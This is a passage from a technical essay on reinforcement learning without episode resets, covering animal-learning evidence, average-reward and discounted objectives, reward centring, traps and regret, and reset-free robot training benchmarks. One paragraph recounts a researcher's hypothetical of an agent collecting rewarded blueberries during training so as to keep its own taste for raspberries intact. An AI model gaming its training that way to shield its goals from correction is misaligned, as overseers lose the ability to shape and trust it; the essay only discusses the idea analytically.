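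Burke and colleagues conclude that researchers should reconsider the trial as the fundamental unit of experience. This supports the second step of Ray's argument. The trials were divisions in the experimenters' records, like the power plant's daily files, and the animals' learning didn't depend on how many trials fitted into an hour. If the result carries over to people, the number of times someone has met a situation is a poor measure of how much they have learnt from it.

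It may not carry over to everything they learn. Linking a tone to sugar is much simpler than playing the piano, and Burke and colleagues suggest that skills need repetition for other reasons, such as having to tell very similar sounds apart. Spacing out the rollouts would not help a language model, because the size of an update in GRPO doesn't depend on how long ago the last reward came.

### What the critics dispute

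Critics have challenged both the interval rule and the backward-looking model. Under an older rule, the speed of learning depends on the gap between trials relative to the length of a trial. *Information, certainty, and learning* describes the two large experiments behind this rule, in which 41 groups of pigeons learnt that a lit key meant food. Trials lasted from 1 to 64 seconds, and the gaps between them from 6 to 768 seconds. Pigeons learnt faster with longer gaps and slower with longer trials, but lengthening both in proportion made no difference.

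The two rules make the same prediction for most of the mice, because their trials were all the same length. The predictions differ when half the tones go unrewarded. That doubles both the trial time and the waiting time per reward, so the ratio stays the same and the older ratio rule predicts no change in the number of rewards needed. Burke and colleagues found that the number halved. Some researchers still defend the ratio rule. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* presents experiments with tones and food pellets in support of one version.

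Neuroscientists disagree more sharply about dopamine. In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a neuroscientist objects that Jeong and colleagues tested only rather simple temporal-difference models. The neuroscientist's own group had used virtual reality to teleport mice towards or away from a reward. Dopamine briefly rose when the mice moved closer and fell when they moved away, as a temporal-difference error should, and the essay reports that the backward-looking model doesn't reproduce this. Joe Paton, another neuroscientist, says in The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* that prediction-error models can explain most of the data from Jeong and colleagues' tests, though his group had not yet published that work. Vijay Namboodiri, whose laboratory developed the backward-looking model, replied that no single version of the prediction-error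 theory explains all the known results.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, designed a more direct test. Their mice learnt that an odour meant a 75 per cent chance of water. Some mice then began to get extra water without warning, while others got the same amount extra after a different odour. The first odour now preceded a smaller share of the rewards in both groups, so a simple backward-looking measure would be the same for both. But only the mice that got water without warning licked less at the first odour. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the backward-looking model by suggesting that mice may come to treat two odours that both precede water as similar. Every reward in the second group would then still follow an odour that the mice treat like the first.

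Both sides of this dispute now explain the data with models in which learning depends on what happens between trials, so the dispute matters less for episodes than it might seem to. Qian and colleagues found that temporal-difference models also failed if they ignored the time between trials. The successful models represented that time and let the animal expect rewards during it.

### Is a lifetime the episode?

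One can also accept that people learn continuously but object that Ray looked for the boundary in the wrong place. On this view, evolution is the training process and a whole human life is one episode. Death clears the memory, and the update comes as some genes spread and others disappear. The return also has a rough cutoff when a person stops having children, though a grandmother can still affect how far her genes spread by helping to raise her grandchildren. Only the world reset is missing, since children are born into the world their parents leave behind.

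If this is right, a person resembles a language model that has been through millions of training episodes and now runs in one very long session. Training would depend on episode boundaries even though deployment would have none. Ray's inference about exploration concerns training, so the human example would no longer support it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, made a similar comparison in a forum comment, likening reinforcement learning that updates at the end of each episode to evolution, and online updating, such as temporal-difference learning, to learning within a lifetime. He was explaining why two arguments about agents that try to protect their own goals led to opposite predictions. Suppose an agent likes raspberries but knows that training rewards it for collecting blueberries. In the evolutionary case, it should collect blueberries, because high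 reward lets it survive with its taste for raspberries intact. In the lifetime case, each blueberry would strengthen a taste for blueberries, so the agent should avoid them, much as people avoid addictive drugs for fear of coming to want them.

A reply to Byrnes based the difference on whether selection acts on whole policies or on parts of them. That seems a better criterion than the timing of updates. GRPO, for example, updates only after every attempt has finished, as evolution would, but it reinforces particular tokens, which is closer to forming a habit.

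The main reply to the evolutionary objection is that the genome carries very little of what a person learns. It has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, or roughly 750 megabytes of information. A common estimate gives the adult brain 100 trillion connections between neurons, and recording one bit about each would take more than 10,000 times as much space. A woman who learns French doesn't pass on any French in her genes, whereas a GRPO update changes the same weights the model will use to answer the next question. People pass on knowledge by teaching and writing, which are closer to an agent's saved notes than to its weights.

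So a lifetime isn't much like a training episode as far as *knowledge* is concerned, and Ray can still say that people acquire nearly all of theirs without resets. But the *ability* to learn can come from a short procedure (the code that trains a large network takes up far less than 750 megabytes), and evolution needed an enormous number of lives to arrive at the human one. The human example shows that such a learner can exist, but not how to find one without episodes. A company could copy evolution quite closely by running millions of short simulated lives to find a good learner and then letting it learn in one long life, but the company's training runs would still consist of episodes.

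## What should an agent maximise when experience never ends?

When an agent's experience never ends, the undiscounted sum of its rewards usually grows without limit. The same is true for nearly every policy it could follow, so comparing totals doesn't show which policy is better.

Suppose an agent at a fork can take either of two loops that lead back to the fork. Loop L takes 2 steps and gives a reward of 1 on the first. Loop R takes 3 steps and gives a reward of 3 on the last. After 60 steps, an agent that always takes L has collected 30 and an agent that always takes R has collected 60. After infinitely many steps, both totals are infinite. A third loop that gave a reward of 1 every million steps would also have an infinite total, so comparing plain sums wouldn't show that R is better.

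Designers can keep the measure of an agent's reward finite by cutting experience into episodes, discounting later rewards, or dividing total reward by the number of steps. These methods can rank the same loops of behaviour differently.

| | Always L | Always R |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 3, … |
| Total in a two-step episode | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.86 |
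| Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | 5.26 | 8.97 |
| Average reward per step | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In a two-step episode, L is the better choice because the episode ends before R's reward arrives. Longer episodes reduce this problem but don't remove it. With four steps and a clock, the best plan is to take R once and then L, for a total of 4. The final switch to L is right only because the episode is about to end.

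Discounting can lead to the same choice, even though it has no sudden cutoff. Going round L brings a reward of 1 now and returns the agent to the fork two steps later, so the value of L is 1/(1 − γ²). The value of R is 3γ²/(1 − γ³). The two are equal when γ is about 0.65, and L has the higher discounted return when γ is lower than that.

Discounting can even keep an agent away from a goal it could have reached. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), which describes discounting as "a kind of mathematical hack", gives an example with costs instead of rewards. The goal is five moves away, and the moves cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with no further cost after that. Staying at the start costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, going to the goal is better, because it has a total cost of 15 while staying has an infinite one. But with γ at 0.9, staying has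 a discounted cost of 10 and going to the goal about 11.4, so the best discounted policy is to stay at the start.

### Average reward and differential values

The *average reward* of a policy π is what it earns per step in the long run:

r(π) = the limit, as n grows, of (1/n) × the expected value of (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)

In the average-reward formulation, a reward a million steps away counts as much as an immediate one. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, call this formulation arguably the most important one for artificial intelligence, though researchers have studied it much less than the episodic and discounted ones.

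The average reward can be used to rank whole policies, but an agent also needs to know which states are good to be in. The *differential value* of a state is the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the average from each. In loop R the average is 1, so the adjusted rewards from the fork are −1, −1 and +2, repeating. Their running total cycles through −1, −2 and 0 without converging, so we use its long-run average, −1, as the fork's differential value. The differential value is 0 one step into the loop and +1 two steps in, just before the reward of 3.

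An agent can learn these values with a version of the temporal-difference update. The target for state s is

r − r̄ + v(s′)

where r̄ is the agent's current estimate of the average reward. There is no γ, because subtracting r̄ already keeps the values finite. The temporal-difference error δ, which is this target minus v(s), now corrects both estimates:

v(s) ← v(s) + αδ

r̄ ← r̄ + ηαδ

α is the step size and η is a positive constant. Suppose the agent has just received the reward of 3, while all its values are still 0 and r̄ is 0.4. Then δ is 3 − 0.4 + 0 − 0, or 2.6. If α is 0.1 and η is 0.5, the value of the state before the reward rises to 0.26 and r̄ rises to 0.53. As the agent repeats the loop many times and α shrinks, r̄ approaches 1 and the values approach −1, 0 and 1. The values may all be shifted by the same constant, but this doesn't affect the agent's choices.

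Wan, Naik and Sutton tested a version that also learns which actions to take. The agent managed a queue for ten servers, accepting or rejecting the customer at the front. Each accepted customer brought a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on their priority. Accepting everyone when a server is free earns about 2.2 per step. The agent learnt to turn some customers away and earned about 2.6, close to the best possible 2.7.

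One weakness of the average is that rewards from any finite stretch of time don't affect it. An agent that takes L for a million steps and R ever after has the same average, 1, as an agent that takes R from the start. Yet the first agent collects 500,000 less reward, and anyone paying for an agent would prefer the second.

The average reward also hides risk. A loop that gives a reward of 1 every step has the same average as one that alternates between 101 and −99. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, show that this is awkward to fix with the usual tools. One standard kind of risk measure is applied at a fixed date, such as the end of an episode. In an endless task, it either ignores everything after that date or, if the date keeps moving later, requires unlimited memory. They instead propose measures of long-run risk, and their worked example uses the average-reward framework.

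### Is discounting a sound objective?

A discount factor γ of 0.9 is high enough to make R the better choice. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) objects on practical and conceptual grounds to simply fixing γ at a high value.

In theory, each task has a critical discount factor above which the best discounted policy also maximises the average reward, but nobody knows its value beforehand. It depends on how long actions take to have their effects. Suppose R took 300 steps and gave a reward of 300 at the end. Its average reward per step would still be 1, but γ would have to exceed about 0.996 for the agent to choose R at the fork. At 0.99, L is worth 50 and R about 16, so the agent would choose L and get half the average reward it could.

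The conceptual objection to discounting concerns *function approximation*, which replaces a table with an entry for each state with something like a neural network. With a table, some policy always has a discounted value at least as high as any other policy's in every state, and that policy is called optimal. A network can't represent every policy, and a change that improves its behaviour in one state may worsen it in another. Suppose one setting of a cleaning robot's weights has a discounted value of 90 from the kitchen and 40 from the hall, while another has values of 60 and 70. Neither is better in both rooms, so neither is optimal under that definition. Naik and colleagues conclude that discounting gives the agent no single number to maximise.

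One could create such a number by averaging the values of different states, but then someone has to choose how much each state counts. Counting only the starting state makes little sense for an agent that may never see it again. The natural choice is to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends there, and then something odd happens:

weighted average of discounted values = r(π) / (1 − γ)

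This holds for the two loops. At γ = 0.5, the three states of R are worth 0.86, 1.71 and 3.43, with a mean of 2, and the two states of L are worth 1.33 and 0.67, with a mean of 1. R scores twice as high as L, as it does on average reward, even though L looks better to an agent at the fork. Changing γ multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so their order never changes. Picking the action with the highest discounted value is therefore different from maximising this score.

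This is a good argument against using discounting to define success in a continuing task, but a weaker one against using it as a learning method. Average reward can be the goal while γ is a setting of the learning algorithm, like the step size. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses γ this way.

### Subtracting the average

High discount factors are hard on a learner because they make all the values large. At γ = 0.99, the three states of R are worth 98.99, 99.99 and 101.01. Only the differences matter for choosing actions, and they are about 1 each, so an error of 1 per cent in the network's estimates can hide them. In general,

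discounted value = r(π)/(1 − γ) + differential value + a small error

The first term is the same in every state, and at γ = 0.999 it would be 1,000.

*Reward centring* removes most of it. The agent subtracts its estimate of the average reward, r̄, from each reward and discounts as before, so the target becomes r − r̄ + γv(s′). In loop R at γ = 0.99, the values become −1.01, −0.01 and 1.01. At γ = 1, they are the differential values.

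The agent could estimate the average reward by averaging the rewards it has received, but this estimate is inaccurate when the agent gathers data with one policy to evaluate another. In one of Naik and colleagues' tests, the policy under evaluation earned 0.25 per step, while the policy gathering the data moved towards the larger reward more often. The simple average settled near 0.5. An estimate corrected using δ, and adjusted for how often each policy chose each action, came much closer to 0.25.

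On the server queue, an agent without centring learnt values of around 268 at γ = 0.99 and 1,434 at γ = 0.999 for the states it met late in training. With centring, these values were 0.42 and 0.51, and performance no longer fell as γ approached 1.

Results were more mixed on larger tasks. Wan and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 in 15 continuing tasks with simulated robots, and most of the algorithms did worse, though two improved greatly at swimming. In one version of the humanoid task, the algorithms lost between 42 and 75 per cent of their advantage over random actions. Adding 100 to every reward did even more harm, ruining the performance of nearly all the algorithms, even though it raises every policy's average reward by 100 and so doesn't change how the policies rank.

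Centring made the algorithms insensitive to the added constant, and it improved performance or left it about the same. The average gain was 9 per cent for PPO and 158 per cent for an algorithm called SAC, but nearly all of SAC's gain came from the swimming task. Its average gain over the other 14 tasks was 7 per cent. Performance still declined at high γ, though much less sharply, so designers of large continuing systems would still have to tune γ.

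The same subtraction can ruin an episodic task. If an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 per step until it finds the exit, the best policy is to leave quickly. The average reward is −1, so after centring every step gives a reward of 0, and wandering for ever is as good as leaving. Reward centring therefore becomes a useful tool for designers once the return cutoff has gone.

### Traps

Long-run average reward ignores any finite loss, so it doesn't show how much an agent loses while it learns. Regret measures this loss as the reward the best policy would have collected over T steps minus the reward the agent collected. Regret is low if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

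If some actions are irreversible, no learner can guarantee low regret in every environment. Suppose an agent faces two doors and can't come back through either. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 per step for ever and the right door leads to nothing. In a second world the doors are swapped, and the agent can't tell beforehand which world it is in. If it takes the left door, it does perfectly in the first world and loses 1 per step for ever in the second. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected loss of 0.5 per step in both worlds, and waiting outside loses 1 per step. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because the agent finds out which door was right only after it can no longer switch.

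But if a world reset returned the agent to the doors every 1,000 steps, the agent would lose at most 1,000 points in the first episode and choose correctly in all the others.

The theory of learning without resets usually excludes traps by assumption. An environment is *communicating* if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other in a finite number of steps with non-zero probability. The two loops satisfy this and the two doors don't. Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, doesn't either, because it can't get up after a fall. (A weaker form of the assumption makes an exception for states that the agent passes through only for a while.)

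Wan, Naik and Sutton use the assumption in their proof that the average-reward method converges. It ensures the best achievable average is the same from every starting point, so a single number r̄ can estimate it. That isn't true in the door example, where the best average is 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other. The proof also requires the agent to update its estimate for every action in every state infinitely often, which is possible only if it can always return to each state. If the agent keeps its estimates in a table, its step sizes shrink suitably and a few further conditions hold, its average reward converges to the best possible one. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and it doesn't cover neural networks.

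The assumption is safe in episodic tasks, because a reset leads from any state back to the start. In Elelimy and colleagues' example of Go, a player can return to any earlier position by starting again and repeating the moves. Without resets, whether the assumption holds depends on the environment. Taken literally, it is false in the real world, because nothing is ever exactly as it was. It may be true enough in a kitchen, where a robot can wipe up spilt milk and buy more, since the robot's description of the state needn't include the milk's age. But if an heirloom breaks, the assumption fails under any description that includes the heirloom.

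### When the best agents never stop learning

An agent doesn't always need to keep learning in an endless task. At the fork, once the agent has learned that R is better, it can take R forever without changing anything. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) reserves "continual" for problems in which the best agents never stop learning.

To define stopping precisely, they begin with a *basis*, a set of fixed ways of behaving. For a neural network, the basis could be all the possible settings of the weights. A learning agent switches between members of the basis in response to experience, as gradient descent does when it changes the weights. The agent has stopped learning if, from some moment on, it behaves exactly like a single member forever. A problem is continual, relative to the basis, if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

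Suppose L and R have a 1 in 1,000 chance of swapping places at every step. A policy of always going right is then mediocre, and the best agents keep changing their policies. Abel and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they switched between ten gridworlds with the same probability, without telling the agent. An agent with a constant step size earned more reward than one whose step size shrank to zero, which they rightly call unsurprising.

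The definition doesn't depend on resets, and its model of an environment covers both episodic and continuing tasks. So even if every important problem were continual in this sense, Ray's prediction wouldn't follow.

Whether a problem counts as continual also depends on the choice of basis. Take the rule "choose whichever loop has paid better lately". If the basis contains only "always left" and "always right", an agent that follows the rule goes on learning for ever. If the basis contains the rule itself, the same agent has stopped, because it is doing one fixed thing. A language model with fixed weights and a file of notes is in the same position. It has stopped learning relative to the possible settings of its weights, but not relative to fixed habits that take no account of the notes. (Whether deployed systems need more than notes is a separate question.)

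Abel and colleagues accept this dependence but reply that hardware and design decisions fix the basis in practice. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning would need some such reference point. That seems fair, though it means that two engineers can disagree about whether a system is still learning even if they agree about everything it does. Abel and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can determine whether a given agent ever settles down. Their definition works with any bounded measure of performance, including the average and the discounted return, so it leaves open what the agent should maximise.

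### Should the foundations go too?

Elelimy and colleagues propose a measure after rejecting much of the framework behind the usual ones. That framework includes the *Markov decision process*, the standard model in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Their objections and replacements are as follows.

| Usual foundation | Objection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
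| Markov decision processes, with states that recur | An agent in the real world can't revisit its past | An environment that may depend on the whole history |
| Optimal policies as the goal | Finding one would end learning | Behaviour throughout the agent's life |
| Expected sum of rewards | Estimating it requires repeated starts | Deviation regret |
| Episodic benchmarks | Agents can succeed in them without continual learning | Environments with no resets and no obvious state |

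The second objection rests on the "big world" hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent in it can represent. Even if the world's laws never change, it will look unpredictable to such an agent, which must keep deciding what to retain and discard. Elelimy and colleagues add that the foundations are hard to replace one at a time, because a researcher who wants an optimal policy needs a decision process that has one, and matching benchmarks.

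They reject average reward as well, because without recoverability it may reflect luck. In their example, an agent that first moves left plays rock-paper-scissors for ever against an opponent who always chooses rock, while one that first moves right plays Go for ever against a strong opponent. An agent that happens to go left will outscore a brilliant learner that goes right, although neither had any information on which to base that first move.

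*Deviation regret* compares the agent with altered versions of itself, in the situations it actually reached. A deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as replacing it with one fixed policy throughout. At each step t, the evaluator takes the history so far as given and compares the expected discounted returns over the next H steps:

deviation regret = average over t of (return with φ from step t − return without φ from step t)

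An agent is adapting well if this falls to zero for every deviation in a chosen set.

Suppose an agent in one of two rooms can stay or switch at each step. Staying gives a reward of 2 in the good room and 1 in the poor one, and switching gives −10. At γ = 0.5, staying for ever is worth 4 in the good room and 2 in the poor one. An agent that has reached the poor room while exploring should stay there, since going back is worth −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8. Deviation regret compares the agent's behaviour only with what it could do from its current position, whereas a stricter kind of regret would keep comparing it with what the agent could have earned in the good room.

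The answer depends on γ, though. Going back becomes worthwhile when γ is above 11/12, or about 0.92. Naik and colleagues objected to this dependence on the discount factor in 2019. Elelimy and colleagues reply that the proof of γ's irrelevance relies on the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state, and that stable shares may not exist without assumptions about recurring states. Discounting may therefore have a purpose, but someone still has to choose γ.

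Deviation regret also barely penalises an agent for entering a trap. If the agent goes through the wrong door, only the steps up to that choice add to its regret, and their weight in the average shrinks towards 0 over its life. Every policy earns 0 behind the door, so the regret there is 0. Elelimy and colleagues accept this and say that such an agent is doing the best it can in its situation. They would lengthen H gradually, so that an agent that could escape from a dead end incurs regret for staying. Low regret is possible under this measure partly because it excludes the lasting loss from a trap, which made low regret impossible before.

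An evaluator can estimate deviation regret from a single life by reweighting what happened, if the agent gives every action at least some minimum probability c at every step. But an agent that keeps trying every action will almost certainly fall into any trap it repeatedly has a chance to enter. The estimates may also be very noisy. In the proof, the bound on the reweighting factor grows as (1/c)^H, where H is the horizon in steps. With c = 0.1 and H = 10, the bound is 10 billion.

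The experiment used saved copies of each agent's own network as the deviations, so none had to be invented. Ten PPO agents trained to swim in simulation for 50 million steps without resets, and all ten had failed by 20 million. From then on, the best saved copy would almost always have collected more reward than the agent did from the same point. A falling average reward would also have revealed the failure, but the comparison shows that the network could represent a better policy, because it had already done so.

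Elelimy and colleagues concede that deviation regret can't be used to rank agents. Two agents that make different first moves face different situations afterwards, so their regrets can't be meaningfully compared. Researchers who want to rank agents may still have to use expected discounted return. Researchers also have yet to build most of the benchmarks that the proposal calls for.

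## What happens when robots and simulated agents are not reset?

Suppose a robot arm is learning to close a door. Once the door is shut, it has to be opened before the arm can try again. In a simulator this takes a line of code, but in a laboratory it takes a person or a purpose-built machine, and the robot learns nothing while it waits.

Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that standard training resets the world every 100 to 1,000 steps, which for a robot means every few seconds or minutes. A laboratory could more reasonably manage a reset every few hours or days, or every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. A run of 3 million steps therefore needs at least 3,000 resets on the standard schedule and at most 30 on the practical one. If each reset takes a person half a minute, that is at least 25 hours of work on the standard schedule and at most 15 minutes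 on the practical one.

Researchers call training with few or no world resets *reset-free* or *autonomous* reinforcement learning. Most of them still want an agent that does its task well from a standard starting position, and change only how it trains.

### Getting stuck

The early results were poor. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a small grid to gather lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad. Each agent saw only the squares around it and got a reward only for a finished salad. Agents trained with resets solved 12 per cent of the test tasks, while those trained without resets solved none. Without resets, agents often ended up in a corner of the map or in an area with no ingredients, where they had no reward to learn from.

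Even 12 per cent is a low success rate, and changing the world instead of the agent worked better. When ingredients kept appearing in new places during training, the agent without resets solved 70 per cent of the tests and the agent with resets solved 95 per cent, although the tests used the original, unchanging world. A changing world partly replaces resets because it presents the agent with new situations without anyone having to move it. But too much change hurt performance, which was worse when the probability of a change at each step was 0.5 than when it was 0.1.

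Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019), in *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, point out that an agent that falls in episodic training loses some reward, but without resets a fall may also stop it from learning anything more. In one of their tests, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper had to match a target speed. An algorithm called TD3, which learns a policy and a value function from replayed experience, averaged a reward of 0.23 per step over its life when the target stayed the same and −2.42 when it changed without warning. In one recorded run, the robot met the new speed but fell over in doing so. An agent that combined TD3 with planning several steps ahead averaged 0.48 when the target changed. Both agents could use a perfect simulator of the current world, which a real robot wouldn't have.

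### Learning to undo the task

An obvious remedy is to teach the robot to put things back itself. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies side by side. The *forward policy* does the task and the *return policy* brings the world back to a starting state. Training goes like this:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. Before the robot acts, the program checks how highly the return policy's value function rates that action. If the return policy earns 1 for getting back to the start and 0 otherwise, the value is roughly the probability of getting back.
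3. If the value is above a threshold, the robot takes the action and the forward policy learns from the result. If it is too low, the program cancels the action and hands control to the return policy. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an *early abort*.
4. The return policy tries to restore the starting state and learns from the attempt.
5. If the return policy has failed a set number of times in a row, a person resets the world by hand.

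Suppose a robot is learning to push a puck around a table. The forward policy proposes a shove towards the edge, but the robot doesn't make it because the estimated chance of getting the puck back afterwards is 0.3, below the threshold of 0.4. Later, when the return policy has become better at retrieving pucks from near the edge, the estimate rises above the threshold and the robot makes the same shove. The region the robot may explore therefore grows as it learns to retrieve the puck from more places.

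In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without lengthening training. On a simulated version of the puck task, the method learnt somewhat more slowly than ordinary episodic training but reached the same reward with half the manual resets. With a simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a much higher reward, probably because the cheetah spent less time at the bottom of the cliff.

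Running the forward policy alone, without ever stopping, can fail even when no action is irreversible. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this with a toy in which the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The forward policy failed to learn the catch because, once the ball was in the cup, the agent got the highest reward by keeping it there, so it never practised catching the ball from below.

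The weak point is that the value estimate is learned from experience, so early in training it may not reflect the danger of a cliff the agent has never encountered. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained several value functions from different random starting weights, using disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar ground. A cautious designer can abort if any of the estimates is below the threshold, but the agent may then explore too little. Even so, the method reduces manual resets but doesn't eliminate them.

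It also leaves the episode boundary largely intact under Meinert and colleagues' proposed test, because a successful return restores the starting state and allows another attempt. The robot now does the resetting instead of a person, which uses some of the robot's steps.

### What the EARL benchmark found

Sharma and colleagues built EARL, a set of six simulated tasks, to compare such methods. The tasks still reset the world, but only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table shows the final policies' success on three of the tasks, averaged over five runs, where 1 is perfect.

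| Training method | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward policy alone | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward and return policies | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Return phase seeks unfamiliar states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Return phase picks starts of rising difficulty | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Learned resets were enough for the mug and the door, and they beat frequent resets on the mug. They achieved almost nothing on the peg. The peg tended to stay near the box it was supposed to go into, so the robot seldom practised from the position on the table where the test began. None of the reset-free methods made progress in a simulated kitchen where the robot had to operate several appliances in one task.

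A method's ranking also depends on whether it is scored during training or in a test afterwards. In the mug task, the forward policy alone did worst in the final test but collected the most reward during training. Like the agent with the ball in its cup, it has an incentive to reach the goal and stay there. That is good behaviour if the mug is meant to stay on its coaster, but it is poor preparation for a test that starts with the mug somewhere else.

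In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained an algorithm called *soft actor-critic* (SAC) and increased the interval between resets from 1,000 steps to as many as 200,000. The performance of a simulated cheetah running on an endless plain fell drastically, even though in theory it shouldn't need resets, because the ground is the same everywhere. They attribute the drop to bootstrapping, in which each value estimate depends on the next. Without an ending, the chain of estimates becomes extremely long. When they treated every thousandth step as an ending in the value updates, without moving the cheetah, its performance recovered. Pardo and colleagues warn against this kind of false ending, but here the distortion was apparently less harmful than the instability that the false endings removed.

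The same change to the value updates failed for a simulated fish that had to swim to a target. Once the fish has arrived, it has to swim away before it can practise arriving again. A world reset would move it away from the target, but the change only makes up for a missing return cutoff, which had been the cheetah's problem.

Newer methods pay more attention to when the agent should turn round. Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, argue that an agent gains little from finishing something it can already do. If the door is nearly closed and the robot reliably closes it from there, the last few centimetres teach it nothing, and it may as well go back and practise the hard part. Their method estimates the agent's competence as

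competence = γᵗ

where t is the number of steps the agent will need to reach its current goal. At γ = 0.99, a goal 10 steps away gives a competence of 0.90 and a goal 200 steps away gives 0.13. The higher the competence, the more likely the agent is to switch direction. (A minimum length for each attempt keeps it from dithering in the middle.) Eysenbach and colleagues' agent turns back when it is likely to get stuck, whereas this one turns back when it is likely to succeed.

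The method matched or beat every earlier reset-free method on three of four EARL tasks. On the door and peg tasks, it also matched or beat training with frequent resets, so the peg task could now be learned without them. Bootstrapping at each switch between policies, as Pardo and colleagues recommend at a time limit, contributed more to this than switching early. Without bootstrapping, the forward policy's values depend on when the other policy takes over. Patil and colleagues tested no tasks with irreversible states, and they warn that their method explores more aggressively and may not suit such tasks.

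Because EARL includes occasional resets, it remains unclear how the same methods would learn without outside help, as Meinert and colleagues note. They also describe AgarCL, a newer test environment in which the game continues after the agent dies. But the agent then respawns, which is a kind of reset.

### Why standard algorithms fail

Wan and colleagues removed every reset from five simulated robot tasks and ran four widely used algorithms (PPO, SAC, TD3 and its predecessor DDPG) for 3 million steps, ten times each. They chose tasks in which the robot can in principle always recover, so no failure could be due to a trap that no algorithm could escape. They then repeated the training with resets at random moments, on average every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps. The last column shows how much the best of these three schedules increased SAC's advantage over random actions.

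| Task | Result without resets | SAC's gain from random resets |
|---|---|---|
| Push an object to a target | All four did reasonably well | None |
| Reach a target | SAC and TD3 mostly succeeded; DDPG collapsed in half its runs; PPO mostly missed | 5% |
| Run on four legs | All four failed in most runs | 150% |
| Stand up from lying | All four failed in most runs | 201% |
| Swim | All four failed in most runs | 1,384% |

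PPO gained far less from the resets than SAC did, between 9 and 34 per cent on the last three tasks, so the lack of resets doesn't explain all of PPO's difficulty.

Wan and colleagues plotted where the robots had been and found two causes. The humanoid that was supposed to stand up spent long periods in nearly the same low position. It could have left that position, but its exploration was too weak to find a way, and a random reset moved it out instead.

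The swimmer had the opposite problem and wandered too far. Its inputs included the angle of its front segment, which could grow without limit as the body turned. During the first million steps of one run, this angle drifted from 0 to −50 radians, or about eight full turns. Eight turns leave the swimmer facing the way it started, but the network kept receiving values outside the range of its earlier inputs. Resets had prevented this by returning the angle to near zero.

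The repair was to report every angle as a number between −π and π. The swimmer's body and the water stayed the same, and there were still no resets, but DDPG's advantage over random actions rose by 1,608 per cent, SAC's by 1,027 and TD3's by 347. In this task the resets had mostly been compensating for a badly chosen input. This is encouraging for Ray, since a designer can fix an input permanently.

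In other tasks, Wan and colleagues let the agent decide when to reset by adding an action that sets the probability of a reset at each step. Many agents did about as well as they had with automatic resets after a fall, and PPO did better in two tasks. But with the humanoid, every algorithm did considerably worse. An agent that controls its own resets must learn to recognise when it can't recover, and the humanoid can get into trouble in many more ways than the simpler robots.

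Automatic resets can also become part of the agent's strategy. When rewards after a fall still counted, a humanoid trained with SAC earned 8.0 per step and fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps. A policy from episodic training earned 6.2 per step in the same continuing task and fell about once. In a further test, raising the penalty for falling from 1 to 100 cut the falls from about 215 to 2, while the reward per step, not counting the penalties, stayed practically the same. For a real robot, a policy that rarely falls is preferable.

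### Removing only the timed resets

In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) removed only the resets triggered by a time limit and kept those that follow a fall. They also adapted SAC to continuing tasks by adding reward centring and treating the restart after a fall as an ordinary step.

Their first difficulty was the reward. Hopper normally gets 1 point for every step on which it doesn't fall, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Once a fall no longer cut off the return, Hopper learnt to dive forward, fall, get reset and dive again. This raised its average reward, but it covered very little ground per attempt. Farrahi and Mahmood removed the point for staying up and subtracted 500 points for each fall, after which the continuing agent hopped as well as the episodic one did. Reward functions written for episodes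 may depend on the return cutoff in ways that are noticed only after it is removed.

They then studied an arm with two joints that had to touch a target. A new target appeared only after a successful touch, which earned 100 points. SAC learnt the task when the arm was reset every 50 steps. Without resets, it failed or learnt much more slowly in most of the ten runs. The arm often stopped moving, or pressed against a joint limit for long periods.

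To find out why, Farrahi and Mahmood switched off SAC's built-in reward for varied actions and replaced the learnt value function with random ones. When they drew a new random function at every step, the arm moved about and sometimes hit a target. When they kept the same random function throughout, the arm hit no targets in the second half of the run. This suggests that SAC had been exploring partly by accident, because its changing values sent the arm to different places. Once the values stopped changing, the arm settled too, and it would have needed a reset to move again.

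The most effective fixes were normalising the signals inside the value network and making the policy more random whenever performance stalled or declined. These recovered the lost performance, and Farrahi and Mahmood found that they also helped on other simulated tasks and on a real robot that learnt from camera images.

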